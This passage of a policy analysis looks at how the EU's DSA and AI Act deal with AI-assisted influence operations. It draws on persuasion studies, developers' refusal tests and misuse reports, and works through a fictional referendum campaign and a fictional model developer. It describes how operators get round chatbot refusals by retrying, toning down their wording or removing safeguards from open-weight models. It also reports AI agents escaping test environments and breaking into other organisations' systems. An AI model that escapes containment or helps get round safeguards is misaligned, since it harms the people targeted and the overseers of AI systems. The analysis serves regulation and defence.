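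For platforms, the factors conflict. A platform has far better information than any official, which favours liability, but it has little to fear from lawsuits. EU law protects it from liability for users' posts that it does not know to be illegal. Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the Act, but a voter who saw a forged memo would struggle to say what she had lost. The DSA's risk duties are a reasonable response to this conflict. They make the company use its own knowledge to choose precautions and expose it to fines where lawsuits are unlikely, though it may still choose weak precautions.

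AI providers are in a similar position but have less information. OpenAI could see that its customers were drafting reports for a fake research centre, but had to look elsewhere to learn whether anyone had read the centre's articles. If an operation uses several models, or runs one on its own computers, a victim may never learn which company to sue. Shavell's argument therefore favours prior rules for providers too, but leaves open whether such rules would stop a determined operator.

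Proving a lawsuit would be extremely expensive in the cases that matter, such as the Romanian election. This weakens the argument that lawsuits have lower administrative costs because most fake networks reach almost nobody and would never come before a court.

### How far the comparison holds

If the magnetic train comes from a factory outside the EU, toy law requires the importer to verify that the manufacturer did the conformity assessment, put its own name on the toy and take action if the train proves dangerous. Inspectors therefore don't have to sue a factory on another continent. The best argument for the analogy with product safety is that very large platforms and the main AI providers resemble importers in this respect, because they are few, identifiable and keen to keep doing business in Europe.

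But an importer chooses its suppliers and can inspect their goods, while a social network accepts posts from anyone within seconds and has no general duty to monitor them. The comparison also has three deeper problems.

Publishing a toy safety standard helps manufacturers and harms nobody, because two-year-olds do not change how they chew in response to it. Publishing a threshold for spotting fake accounts would also help the people running them. Notified bodies can wait up to five years to review a toy certificate, while a detector can be out of date as soon as operators change their habits. Product law does have some experience with adversaries. Internet-connected toys must include safeguards against cyberattacks and fraud, and manufacturers have to update their safety assessments when they learn something new. A standard for manipulation could similarly require regular attacks by testers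 instead of a fixed threshold.

Product safety law is harder to apply to deliberate misuse. It expects manufacturers to anticipate careless or childish behaviour, but nobody considers a kitchen knife defective because a buyer can stab someone with it. AI providers can fairly say that a model that writes convincingly as a local resident is like the knife, since novelists and game designers want that ability too. But if a provider knows people use its tool to run fake accounts and only forbids this in its terms of service, the ban is much like the "not for children under three" label on the toy train. Toy law does not accept a warning in place of a safer design when the dangerous use is foreseeable.

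The second problem is that nobody has agreed how to measure the harm or what level of it is safe. The toy regulation sets limits for arsenic, cadmium, lead and other metals at half the level that the EU's scientific advisers consider safe. EU law sets no such limit for manipulation, though researchers are trying to measure how well models manipulate people. Palumbo argues that the DSA and the AI Act are unprecedented in EU law because they require companies to manage risks to politically contested values, such as civic discourse, that the law leaves largely undefined. No accepted theory explains how posts on a platform or the output of a model damage a society as a whole.

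Product law can limit a hazard without measuring the harm it causes, which weakens this objection. Toy rules limit the lead in paint, and a regulator could likewise limit something measurable, such as the share of recommended posts that come from fake accounts. The general safety requirement also covers hazards that have no numerical limit. But scientists know roughly how much lead harms a child, and they have no comparable estimate of how fake accounts affect elections. Any limit on fake accounts would be a political choice, and companies would challenge it in court.

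The third and most serious problem is that the rules would apply to speech. A toy train with a loose magnet is dangerous whoever sells it, but the sentence "these turbines ruin the view" is legitimate when the retired teacher writes it and deceptive when it comes from a fictitious resident. An inspector who examined only the text would find no defect. The EU can ban a whole family of chemicals from toys with little loss to children because manufacturers have other materials, but a ban on a type of political argument would silence the people who believe it. It would also be odd to ask the organisations that write toy safety standards to define acceptable persuasion.

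Product safety law therefore best suits features that work the same way whatever people say, such as account registration, automated posting and the rules by which a recommender treats new accounts. For example, an auditor could test the sign-up process with invented accounts without judging any posts. A regulator would still have to decide whether a platform passes if 20 of 400 such accounts get through, with little science to guide it. It could set a provisional limit and tighten it as results come in, provided that it also tested how many genuine newcomers the same checks turned away.

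## What does the AI Act require of AI providers on manipulation?

Four rules in the AI Act concern manipulation, though the Act has no chapter on influence operations. The rules apply to different companies from different dates, and only the one on high-risk systems closely follows toy safety law.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5: banned practices | Anyone who supplies or uses the system | The system deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
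| Annex III, point 8: high-risk systems | Mainly the provider | The system is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50: synthetic content | Providers and deployers | Providers must make outputs "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated"; deployers must disclose deepfakes and some texts | 2 August 2026 |
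| Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### The ban on manipulative techniques

The first ban in Article 5, whose text the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes online, sets four conditions:

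1. An AI system uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

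The ban covers use as well as sale, so it binds the contractor in the wind-power case. He clearly meets the first condition, because 400 invented residents and a forged memo are deceptive, and his client pays him to distort votes. The third condition is harder to prove, because an authority would have to show that some people voted differently because of the invented residents, even though ballots are secret.

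The fourth condition, significant harm, is even harder to meet. The Act's preamble describes it mainly as harm to people's physical or psychological health or their financial interests. A lost referendum on wind power is none of these, although the wording leaves some room for other harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the ban as a way to protect people's ability to decide autonomously. That purpose applies more clearly to a chatbot that talks a lonely customer out of their savings than to a campaign that slightly nudges thousands of voters.

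A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that anyone made a different decision. If the contractor aimed his residents at pensioners who struggle to pay for heating, an authority would have less to prove, but it would still have to show significant harm.

The ban's requirements for the company behind the chatbot are less clear. Article 5 refers to a system that itself deploys manipulative techniques, whereas the contractor's chatbot writes an ordinary complaint about turbines and the contractor adds the false name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but Article 5 doesn't mention safeguards.

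Lawmakers were more explicit when they added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the preamble of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), the ban also covers systems not designed for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Its examples of safeguards include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection.

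A similar rule for manipulation would be much harder to apply, because software can often recognise a sexual image but not an invented author. A provider would have to look for signs in the customer's behaviour, such as a request for 400 biographies of people from the same town.

### Systems built to influence votes

The high-risk rules cover the sort of product that a company might openly sell to political parties, such as a chatbot that argues with undecided voters. Under Article 9, its provider must run a risk management process for as long as the product exists:

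1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the product as intended. The chatbot might, for example, invent a policy and attribute it to a rival party.
2. Estimate how serious these risks are, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A party might run the chatbot under invented names.
3. Add any risks that appear in data collected after the product's release.
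4. Adopt countermeasures. The provider must first try to remove the risk through design, for instance with an opening disclosure that customers can't switch off. It must then control what remains, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training.
5. Test the product before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The provider repeats the process as it learns more. It carries out the conformity assessment for this kind of product itself, without a notified body.

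The contractor's chatbot falls outside these rules because they cover only systems "intended to be used" for the listed purposes. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company that sells a general assistant for letters, recipes and computer code has not said that its product is meant to influence referendums. Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only if the stated purpose has already made the system high-risk.

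Article 25 partly closes this gap by treating anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk as its new provider. From December 2027, the contractor would therefore have to assess the risks of his fake residents, draw up technical documentation and put a CE marking on the result, which no covert operator will do. The original company would normally have to give the new provider information, access and other help, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in the chatbot's terms can be enough to remove this duty, whereas a warning on a toy does not have the same effect.

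If foreseeable use were enough to make a system high-risk, every general chatbot would qualify, since all of them can write a campaign leaflet. Providers would then need a full conformity assessment for products that people mostly use for other things. The intended-purpose test keeps the category small, but it also means that the rule applies mainly to companies that are open about a high-risk purpose.

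The rule excludes even openly political systems, such as software for organising a campaign, if voters don't see their output directly. The contractor's software that analyses replies and drops weak arguments might also be excluded if it were a separate product, although it shapes everything the voters read.

These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. France will therefore elect a president in 2027 before any provider of a system for influencing votes has to follow Article 9.

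### Marking and disclosing synthetic content

Article 50 applies whether or not the purpose is political. Providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on "matters of public interest".

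In the wind-power case, the chatbot's provider would have to mark the memo and the residents' posts. The contractor would have to label the memo if it is a deepfake, and probably any AI-written article about it on the fake newspaper's website. He might not have to label the residents' posts, because it is debatable whether a complaint about the view is meant to inform the public. If he built the software that replies to voters, he may also be its provider and have to ensure that voters are told they are dealing with AI. He would ignore these duties, so only the marks from the chatbot's provider would remain.

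The exceptions matter more for an operation like the Iranian one, which used ChatGPT to polish articles by invented journalists. Providers don't have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or leave the meaning of the user's text largely unchanged, which could cover much of that polishing. Deployers don't have to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that edits and prints such an article meets both conditions, even if the named author doesn't exist.

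A voluntary code sets out how to meet these duties. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. OpenAI has signed it and uses both attached records of origin and invisible watermarks. The 400 residents produce mostly text. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that in August OpenAI had extended its marking to audio but still described text as a future step.

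The transition period for Article 50 has ended. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Providers of newer systems and all deployers had to comply from August.

### Which models pose a systemic risk?

Article 55 applies to models rather than finished products, so it can cover the developer of a general chatbot however the chatbot is advertised. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread widely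 through products built on the models.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who drafted the code of practice for these duties expected them to cover only about five to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

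This focus makes it harder to apply the rules to manipulation. A much weaker model can write 400 residents' complaints, so a developer could argue that ordinary influence operations are not specific to the most advanced models. Its duty would then cover only what a new model adds, such as unusually persuasive conversation or the ability to run a swarm without supervision.

### The Code of Practice

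Article 55 requires developers to test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary text that independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three, requires signatories to assess every covered model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

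The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Unlike Article 5, it doesn't require proof that anyone changed a decision or suffered harm. Because the definition includes "enabling" such distortion, it also covers what customers do with the model.

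Still, the definition focuses on how well a model persuades and deceives. The Russian group behind Dark Clark used ChatGPT mostly for reports to its superiors, and a model's skill at writing such reports is unlikely to count as a capability for harmful manipulation.

Signatories follow a fixed sequence:

1. **Framework.** The company describes how it will manage systemic risk and which results it will accept. It finalises this document at least two weeks before release and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
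2. **Scenarios.** For each risk, it describes how the model could lead to harm.
3. **Analysis.** It collects outside evidence, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates how likely and severe it would be.
4. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with its own risk tiers. These must be measurable, rest on the model's capabilities and include at least one level that the model has not reached. It also has to add a safety margin.
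5. **Mitigation.** If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed. It has to add safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring or limited access, and then assess the risk again.
6. **Model Report.** It explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, normally by the day of release. It updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.
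7. **Monitoring and incidents.** It watches how people use the model and reports serious incidents.

From the day the company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

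The reporting rules have no separate category for harm to an election. An operation against a referendum would have to count as a breach of fundamental-rights rules, which the developer has 15 days to report. If the developer discovered the 400 residents on the day the forged memo appeared, two weeks before the vote, it could report them the day after the vote and still meet the deadline.

Outsiders may also learn little from the reports. Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas the DSA requires very large platforms to publish their risk assessments every year. However, the Code requires signatories to give suitable outside evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than a reference model already judged safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication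 of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### One model, from scenario to release

Suppose a fictional company, Corvid, has trained a model using 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the Act's threshold. Every figure below is invented.

Corvid's staff write one scenario in which a contractor runs 400 accounts posing as residents before a referendum, and another in which the model gradually wins over a minister's adviser in a long private conversation. The Code calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios, and Corvid decides that two are enough. Neither covers an invented journalist who pitches articles to newspapers, a technique that has reached larger audiences than fake accounts.

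Next, Corvid tests persuasion. Volunteers rate a fictional town's parking scheme from 0 to 100. Some then read a leaflet by a professional campaigner, and others chat with the model. The leaflet shifts opinions by six points on average and the model by nine, so the model is 1.5 times as persuasive. The Code requires rigorous testing but doesn't specify what the model should be compared with. If Corvid had instead used a campaigner who spoke to volunteers in person and shifted their opinions by eight points, the ratio would be only about 1.1.

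Corvid's framework sets the limit at twice the effect of the leaflet. It adds a safety margin of 20% in case the test understates what the model can do:

1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8

This is below 2, so the risk is acceptable and Corvid can proceed. With a margin of 40%, the result would be 2.1 and Corvid would have to stop. A competitor with the same test results, the same 20% margin and a limit of 1.7 would also have to stop. Both companies could follow the Code, because it requires them to justify their limits and margins but doesn't set the numbers.

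Corvid has also let the model run 400 personas in a copy of a social network, and 250 of them are still active and consistent after a month. For a contractor, this may be the more useful ability, since it replaces a whole team of writers. But Corvid defines its risk tiers only by persuasion, so the result can't block the release. The company still trains the model to refuse bulk requests for fake residents, and for the first three months it offers the tools for running many accounts only to vetted customers.

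On the day of release, Corvid sends the AI Office its Model Report, with at least five random samples from each relevant test and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The AI Office can question all of Corvid's choices later. The company must explain them in writing, and an official could reasonably ask why the test with 400 personas has no tier. But the law contains no number that Corvid has exceeded. Any fixed number could become outdated within months, so leaving the choice to companies is defensible, but the assessments are then only as strict as the companies and the AI Office make them. Signatories are still working on the basics. At its third meeting, a taskforce of signatories led by the Commission discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

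### Who signed, and what refusal means

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, which covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the list either.

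A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. It has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but the Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code matters for manipulation mainly because signatories must always assess harmful manipulation as a risk. The Act itself does not say this, so a company that hasn't signed could leave manipulation out of its assessment by arguing that its model adds nothing to the risk. The Commission could reply that the Act's preamble lists disinformation and harm to democratic processes as examples of systemic risk, but it would have to win that argument.

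### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use all its powers over general-purpose models, from demanding documents to imposing fines. In September a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of a recall, the most drastic of these powers, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). But developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

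The AI Office would enforce Articles 5 and 50 against OpenAI over ChatGPT, but a national authority would handle the contractor's software. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as the contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

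Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, reads the requests as a sign that the cooperative phase is over.

The publicly known cases involve hacking. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies, but it may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

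The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happens during testing. If it doesn't, the AI Office may struggle to examine a company's manipulation tests until the model is on the market.

The Commission has announced no case about manipulation under any of the four rules. The closest it has come is asking the developers of the most advanced models how they monitor the use of those models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered this as well as security and external evaluation. OpenAI found the Russian and Iranian operators through this kind of monitoring, and a developer that doesn't look for such customers will have no incidents to report.

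## Do model tests and safeguards reduce manipulation?

The AI Act's duties on advanced models depend on developers being able to measure how well their models manipulate people and then make misuse harder. Researchers can now measure persuasion fairly well. There is much less evidence that safeguards stop real influence operations, and most of it comes from the developers.

### How persuasive chatbots are

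*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved participants 11.8 points towards its side, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and xAI's Grok 3 9.1.

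Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also varied how they trained and instructed the models.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
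| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

For the third row, the team trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This takes much less computing power than training a larger model, which matters because the AI Act uses the computing power used in training to decide which models to presume dangerous.

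Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. They persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so a filter for false claims would probably leave most of its persuasive power intact.

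Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found similar effects in real election campaigns. They assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the *Nature* paper. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results may not carry over to ordinary politics.

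### From a score to a release decision

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

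Before a frontier model's first public release, Google tests it against an alert threshold that should trigger before the model reaches the critical level. If the model sets off the alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards, such as refusal training, monitoring and account checks. It also needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model.

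Google's research for this level measures whether a model changes people's minds and how often it tries to manipulate them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a model with explicit steering, a model without it or no AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and observe what participants do.

The framework does not give a number for "substantially", and the size of the effect depends on the set-up tested. The average set-up in Hackenburg's study moved opinions by 9.4 points, but the researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9. A developer that tested only an ordinary set-up could therefore badly underestimate the effect a determined operator would achieve. Google plans to include such enhancements in its tests, but *Google DeepMind's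 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Google recommends only moderate security for a model at this level, reasoning that manipulation does harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself. It also calls the level exploratory because research on severe manipulation is at an early stage.

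OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent document. It said it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. As a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice, however, it still has to assess harmful manipulation.

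Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tests for misuse in elections before it launches a model. It publishes the results as success rates, and *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) sets no score that would block a release. OpenAI's practical plans look similar to Anthropic's. Tech Policy Press noted the similarities between the two companies' statements on the 2026 US midterm elections.

OpenAI's choice is easier to defend than it may appear. If a lack of persuasive skill rarely limits covert campaigns, looking for actual campaigns may achieve more than testing how well a model argues.

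### The missing audience

The best evidence on that question is a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

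| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues had expected almost every user in the covert group to encounter the message, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60%, but the chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because a passing mention also persuades less than a proper argument. Among users the message did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

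Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could detect this kind of manipulation by checking whether a chatbot starts to give more political answers to the same questions.

The experiment tests a dishonest chatbot company, whereas the wind-power contractor has to approach strangers on a social network. His problem is probably worse. Suppose that he needs to change 20,000 votes and that each of his fake residents can persuade as well as the open conversation did. At 21 percentage points per conversation, he needs

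20,000 / 0.21 ≈ 95,000 conversations

Over two weeks, that is about 17 conversations a day for each of 400 accounts, which software could easily handle. But 95,000 people would have to agree to a long argument about turbines with a stranger. The participants in the experiments were paid, and few Americans have firm views on basic income. If people instead saw only passing remarks, and these worked as well as the covert chatbot, he would have to reach two million voters.

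Laboratory scores therefore cover only the effect on people who are already paying attention. Velez and colleagues want future tests to also measure how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary life. For a social media campaign, the platform has that information but the model's developer does not. Velez and colleagues also warn against complacency, because a one-point effect could decide a close election and people are starting to use chatbots for more things.

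### Refusals

Anthropic's tests are closer to what an operator needs. One uses 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that followed the steps of an influence operation, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.

An operator can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 94% chance of an appropriate response, one who made 20 attempts would have a 71% chance of getting at least one inappropriate response from Opus 4.7. But repeated attempts also give the company more to detect through monitoring.

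In 2026 Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole influence operation without human prompting. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarises the Mythos Preview results, reports that the model still could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. That was in April, so newer models may do better.

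These results show that refusal training works when a request reveals its purpose, but does much less to stop models from helping with the paperwork that real operators ask for. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that ChatGPT had declined to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but that the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on wider covert operations.

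Models can also fail to refuse plainly harmful requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a person in rural Bangladesh whose program asked Claude for false news stories in Bengali, in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The output favoured the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, so Claude must have completed about 100 batches. The models may have been older than those in the April tests, but refusal rates in tests still cannot be assumed to hold in use.

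### Monitoring and bans

The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic banned them and built detectors for the operation's patterns of behaviour, because it expected the operator to come back. Social networks also face operators who replace banned accounts, but losing an AI account is less of a setback because it needs no followers.

A ban may also just send an operator to another AI provider. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a probable Russian operation had returned and was using ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' models. No provider can see what a banned customer does elsewhere, so no one has measured how much activity bans prevent.

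Many operations reached few people even before they lost their accounts, so their low reach isn't evidence that bans work. Anthropic found no sign that the Bangladeshi videos had spread beyond the channels that posted them. It rated a commercial operation aimed at Malaysian voters, with about 1,000 fake X accounts, as Category Two on the Breakout Scale, meaning the operation appeared on several platforms but did not reach real communities. Claude had refused some of the operator's requests, but the operator toned down the wording and carried on.

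Writers for Russian state media already had an audience through their outlets. Four accounts used Claude to write and translate articles, captions and broadcast scripts for outlets such as Sputnik and RT, work that would otherwise have needed a larger staff. Anthropic could match only some of the output to published items, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

Bans are probably most useful for the information they produce. A provider can read an operator's plans, which a social network never sees. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic found software for managing fake accounts, a fake news site and invented dossiers in one customer's work, and published a list of domains and accounts that other companies could use. Another investigation linked about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts to a single customer. Such a list could be more useful than the ban to a platform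 trying to remove a whole network before it has an audience.

Propagandists can spread false claims through a chatbot without using it themselves. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that when NewsGuard asked Claude about false pro-Kremlin claims as a typical user might, Claude repeated the falsehood 15% of the time, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier NewsGuard audits, Claude had cited such sources 4% of the time. The propagandist only has to publish material that the chatbot finds, so there is no account to ban and nothing suspicious in the user's question.

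### Marks and labels

Labels depend on someone detecting the synthetic content, and most of the false or misleading AI-generated posts that Science Feedback examined had no visible label. Watermarks in images and audio help platforms that look for them, but the fake residents mostly write text.

Even a label that everyone sees may not change what people believe. The persuasion experiments offer indirect evidence, since their participants generally knew that they were talking to a machine. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat as an attempt to persuade them, and it still changed their views. Velez and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. The arguments therefore seem to be about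 as persuasive whether people attribute them to a person or to software.

Velez and colleagues cite 2026 research in which people found a chatbot less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased, and another study in which a short lesson in AI literacy offered some protection. This suggests that a warning about bias, such as "a gas company paid for this", may be more useful than the label "AI generated this", although the experiments used chatbots, not posts in a feed.

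The effect of an AI label also depends on the type of content. The forged ministry memo persuades people only if they think the ministry wrote it, so a reliable label could remove most of its effect. A label does not change the argument in a complaint that turbines spoil the view. And if most honest users' posts also carry an AI label because the users had AI correct their spelling, the label will do little to identify deceptive users.

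### What open-weight models change

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor or ban users, and others can remove the model's refusals. Google DeepMind gives this as a reason for protecting the parameters of its most capable models.

Open-weight models can also persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues applied the reply-picking method to Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Its effect rose from about six points to nine, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Velez and colleagues tested two newer models in a separate survey experiment. A single conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, which is open-weight, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The samples were small enough that much of this gap could be chance.

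It is much harder to find out which models operators use. OpenAI and Anthropic can report only on their own customers, so operators who run their own models don't appear in their reports. The reported cases do show that many operators still choose commercial chatbots, including operators in Russia and Iran who have reasons to avoid American companies. Convenience and quality presumably outweigh the risk of exposure.

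The clearest public hint of such an operation comes from two 2025 articles. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios) reported that leaked documents indicated GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune connected the company's public platform with DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model. Neither article shows which model wrote any particular post.

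Safeguards on commercial models delay the misuse of abilities that only the strongest models have. In Anthropic's tests, only the two strongest models completed more than half the tasks in an autonomous campaign, and even they would have needed substantial human direction. The safeguards do little to stop someone from generating 400 plausible complaints, because models that anyone can download already write them well.

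Open-weight models can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. When Google decides whether a risky model is safe to release, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival model is equally manipulative and has few safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, all of their safeguards can become as weak as those of the least careful developer.

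## Which operations escape both the platform rules and the AI rules?

The wind-power contractor can avoid refusals and account bans by running an open-weight model on his own computers in an office outside the EU. He still needs other companies' services to reach voters, and the rules for those companies differ at each step.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing posts on his own computers | Nothing | Developers of the most capable models must assess risks before release (enforceable since August 2026, or from August 2027 for models released before August 2025). The contractor must not use manipulative AI likely to cause significant harm (since February 2025) | Nobody can monitor or cut off a downloaded copy |
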